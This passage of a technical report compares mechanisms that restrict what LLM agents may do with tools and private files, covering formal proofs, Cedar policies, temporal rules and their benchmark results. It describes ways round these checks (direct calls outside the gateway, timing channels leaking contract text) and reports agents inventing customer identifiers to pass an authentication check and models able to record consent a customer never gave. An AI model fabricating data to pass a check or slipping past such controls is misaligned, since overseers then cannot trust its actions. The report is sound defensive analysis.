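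The proof assumes that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the framework's list of actions, and the theorem applies to real software only if this is true. Moon and Varshney call this condition *effect exclusivity*, which is the same as complete mediation.

For the contracts, a company would choose the folder and approve a summarising tool but no tool that sends data. The agent could then never call an email tool, whatever sequence of actions it took. If the agent also needs email to deliver its summaries, this policy no longer prevents a leak, because it checks which tool the agent calls but not what the message contains. Π can refer to arguments and past events, so a stricter policy could limit the recipients or forbid email after a private read, but someone would have to write and prove it. No policy of this kind can determine whether a summary reveals too much. In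 an ordinary agent, the model also reads the contracts, so a cloud provider would receive them.

Proofs like this used to take specialists a long time. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs, and Dafny's error reports guided the repairs. They made four runs on two small workflows, and every final proof passed. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and Dafny checked each path through a workflow in at most 2.5 seconds. This takes little computation, but PocketFlow is a tiny framework, and Moon and Varshney leave larger ones such as LangChain to future work.

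The proof does not cover the Python runtime, the operating system, timing or concurrency. Concurrency is a serious omission for an agent framework, because the actions that Khan saw go ahead during approval pauses were running in parallel with the pause.

### Cedar rules for single calls

AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents, places a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks each tool call, as the agent makes it, against the customer's rules, which are written in an open-source language called Cedar. Once a customer attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. A rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it.

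Rules can depend on the arguments of a call and on facts about the user. In one example from AWS, an agent may apply a bulk discount only for a Platinum customer who orders at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token, so the model can't invent it. The model supplies the quantity, and the rule rejects any value below 50. The gateway also hides tools that the rules would always deny, so the model doesn't waste turns calling them.

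In the contracts task, one rule would permit reads from the folder, and email would be blocked because no rule permits it. If the agent needed email, another rule could permit only certain recipients. Cedar cannot by itself express "no email after the agent has read a contract", because it stores no state and gives identical requests the same answer. This restriction is deliberate, as it keeps decisions fast and makes the rules easier to analyse mathematically.

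Odersky and colleagues object that such policies offer little more than access lists. This understates what conditions on arguments can do, but Cedar cannot trace where the text of an email came from. Since June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), rules can also use the results of content filters, including one for sensitive information. A filter might catch a contract pasted into an email but could presumably miss a paraphrase, even if the rule acts consistently on the filter's result.

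### Agent-C and the order of calls

Agent-C, the system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, keeps the history that Cedar leaves out. A rule for the contracts could read:

¬Seq(read(path = p), contains(p, "contracts"), send(to = r), True)

This forbids any run in which the agent reads a file whose path contains "contracts" and later sends a message to anyone. Rules can also query the tools' data, so a shop can require that a refund go to the original payment method or a gift card.

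When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run and translates the record and the rules into logic. The Z3 solver then checks whether the run can still satisfy the rules. Agent-C allows the call only if Z3 confirms that it can. Otherwise, including when Z3 runs out of time, Agent-C blocks the call and has the model generate another.

The rule above is blunt, because it blocks a harmless "I've finished" as well as a stolen contract. Rules about the future are also weaker than rules about the past. Agent-C can require the agent to close a file after opening it, but it can't make the agent close the file once the agent has stopped. Such a run ends with an error, and the whole-run guarantee covers only runs that end normally.

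The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, plus 17 new tasks in each domain. In the new tasks, the user tried to make the agent break the rules. Each table cell gives the result without Agent-C, then with it.

| Model and domain | Ordinary tasks with no violation | Ordinary tasks completed within the rules | Harmful goal achieved in hostile tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
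| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 13.7% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% | 5.9% → 0% |

The design should produce the 100% result if the code works, so the completion rates are more informative. They rose in every row, probably because a rejected call led to another attempt instead of ending the task. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow the written rules more often without help.

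### When the specification is wrong

A machine enforces a rule as written, which may differ from what its writer meant. Moon and Varshney found an example in one of their two workflows, which let an agent read documents from an approved list. The standard policy template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the model that wrote the specification could read the workflow's code, it left the tool-call field empty. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because the list of calls was empty, and the proof did not restrict which documents the agent read.

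Dafny accepted that proof, which also passed three extra checks meant to catch bad specifications, including one that inserts an error and confirms that the proof then fails. When the model could not read the code, it recorded the documents as if they were tool calls, and the rule worked as intended. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each part of a policy applies to something that can happen.

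The file-reading rule may have a simpler fault. In the published proof, "below the chosen folder" is a condition on the path called `StartsWith`. If this only compares text, as its name suggests, the path `/work/contracts/../payroll` satisfies it, even though the two dots lead out of the contracts folder. Other code may resolve such paths first, but users would then have to trust that code too.

Agent-C's tests have a different kind of gap, in how they record consent. Some τ-bench policies require the customer's explicit consent before a change, so the researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed` to record it. Rules can require a call to this tool before the change, but the model makes the call, so it could record consent that the customer never gave. MCP servers that accept `confirm=true` from the model have the same problem.

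TACIT depends on someone listing the folders that hold private files. If an employee saves a contract anywhere else, the program receives it as plain text and the compiler raises no error.

Cedar is simple enough that AWS can check its rules before they take effect. The analysis detects rules that permit everything, can never permit anything, or cancel each other out. It also compares versions of a rule. In one example, an editor adds the condition "and the quantity exceeds 200" to a rule that blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products. The rule now allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, even though it looks stricter, and the analysis labels the change "more permissive". It can't detect that someone typed the wrong partner's email domain, because the resulting rule is still consistent.

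Many teams will ask a language model to write the formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the whole field. It cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A proof based on a mistranslation gives false assurance, which can be worse than having no proof.

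Those figures are probably too pessimistic for agent rules today. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a complete planning problem is harder to translate than a rule like "authenticate the customer first". When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C's retail rules from the English policy, they gave exactly the same results on ordinary tasks as the handwritten rules. That was a single test with one small agent model, so a person should still read the rules. Cedar's rules are the easiest of the four to read.

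### Tools and code outside the guarantee

TACIT works with any agent that supports MCP, including Claude Code, but Claude Code also has its own tools for reading files and running commands. If these stay on, the agent can read a contract without writing any Scala. In some of the tests, the agent's only tool was one for running Scala, and a company would have to set up its agent the same way. The compiler also cannot check programs that TACIT starts, such as the version-control tool git, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox.

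The other designs have similar gaps. AgentCore checks only the calls that go through its gateway. A direct Python call bypasses PocketFlow's proof, and if the framework offers a general shell command as an action, the guarantee covers little more than the decision to run a shell. Agent-C assumes no other process changes the tools' data, so an order could change owners between the check and the refund. A network that allows only the checked route would close most of these gaps, as Khan showed with SoundGate.

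Beneath each guarantee is some code that users have to trust:

- **TACIT:** the Scala compiler, the capability library and the trusted model. Capture checking is still an experimental feature. Machine-checked proofs cover its basic type system but not yet the restricted version of Scala that agents write. Library authors can also mark a module as safe without any check by the compiler, much like an unsafe block in Rust.
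- **PocketFlow:** Dafny, its translation into Python, and a small piece of code that turns the model's output into actions.
- **AgentCore:** the gateway, the Cedar engine and whatever issues the login tokens.
- **Agent-C:** Z3, the translation of the rules into logic, and the functions that look up the tools' data, which the tools' developers supply.

If Anthropic's experience with sandboxes applies here, the new custom parts are more likely to fail than mature ones such as Z3, so a review of TACIT should start with its library.

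Data can leak through timing even without a bug. A program could process a contract quickly if its first bit is 0 and slowly if it is 1, and the delay could reveal the bit to the cloud model. Odersky and colleagues exclude such timing channels from their guarantee. At one bit per call, leaking a 128-bit key would take 128 calls, which is feasible for an unattended agent. A contract of 10,000 characters would take about 80,000 calls, so a limit on the number of calls would protect long documents better than short secrets.

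### Whether the agent can still do its work

TACIT's agents performed about as well writing Scala as they did making ordinary tool calls. On customer service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved 125 with Scala and 130 with ordinary tool calls. At most 8% of the programs needed another attempt after a compiler error.

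However, these tests mainly measure whether models can write the language. AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, is a better test of working with protected data. Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT's results on it with published results for CaMeL, a system that tracks untrusted data while a program runs. They describe the completion rates as comparable, but this overstates the similarity for one of the two models, o4-mini. With that model, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks against CaMeL's 81.4%, and 47.6% of tasks in the messaging program Slack against 68.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two systems' rates were closer, except on travel tasks, where TACIT completed 64.3% and CaMeL 1.4%.

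Both systems blocked nearly every attack. TACIT's one recorded failure barely counts as one, because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted public reviews in which the attacker had recommended another.

*The Verifier Tax*, by Dantas and colleagues, also used τ-bench but reports much worse results. Even when checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Some agents invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication check. An invented identifier would fail Agent-C's retail rule, which requires an earlier, successful customer lookup and compares its result with the order's owner. The two studies also used different models and handled blocked calls differently. Together they suggest that a check interferes less with task completion when it tests the right fact and leaves the agent a permitted way to continue.

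Agent-C's checks increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B by 44%, from 333 seconds to 480. For a customer waiting in a chat, that delay could matter more than a small gain in task completion. The Scala compiler usually takes less than a second per program, and Cedar is designed to avoid long calculations.

### Which designs are in production

| Design | When it checks | What it can express for the contracts task | Status in December 2026 |
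|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Before a program runs | Contract text never reaches an unapproved destination, including the cloud model | Open-source prototype |
| Containment verification | A proof in advance, then a check on each action | Reads only in the folder, and only approved tools | Research prototype |
| Cedar in AgentCore | Before each call | Reads only in the folder, and email only to approved recipients | Commercial product |
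| Agent-C | Before each call, using the history of the run | No email after reading a contract | Research prototype with public code |

Of the four, only AgentCore's policy checks are in production. AWS previewed them in December 2025, and its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release on 3 March 2026. Nine months is a short record, and AWS does not appear to have published how many customers attach rules to their gateways or how often they loosen them. The strict default applies only after a customer attaches a policy, so the protection is still optional. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reported on 2 December that AWS has also previewed separate identities for individual agents and further rule checks.

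The research on such designs is thin. In a survey of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine main claims in the field and gave seven the lowest rating, "Very Low", meaning that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. They consider run-time monitoring the most mature approach, but its guarantees mostly cover single steps or short sequences. The survey includes Agent-C but not TACIT or containment verification.

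The survey also has weaknesses. One person selected the studies, and when three of the researchers repeated the search in September, they found only 13 of the original 38. They also found ten earlier papers that all three would have included. The low grades still seem fair, because the designs in this section have mostly been tested by the people who built them.

The prototypes have no record of durability. Their results show that the checks work in tests, before any team has had a deadline and a reason to add an exception. But these designs make exceptions easy to count. A team could track the number of library modules marked safe without proof, tools added to the approved list, and Cedar rules made more permissive.
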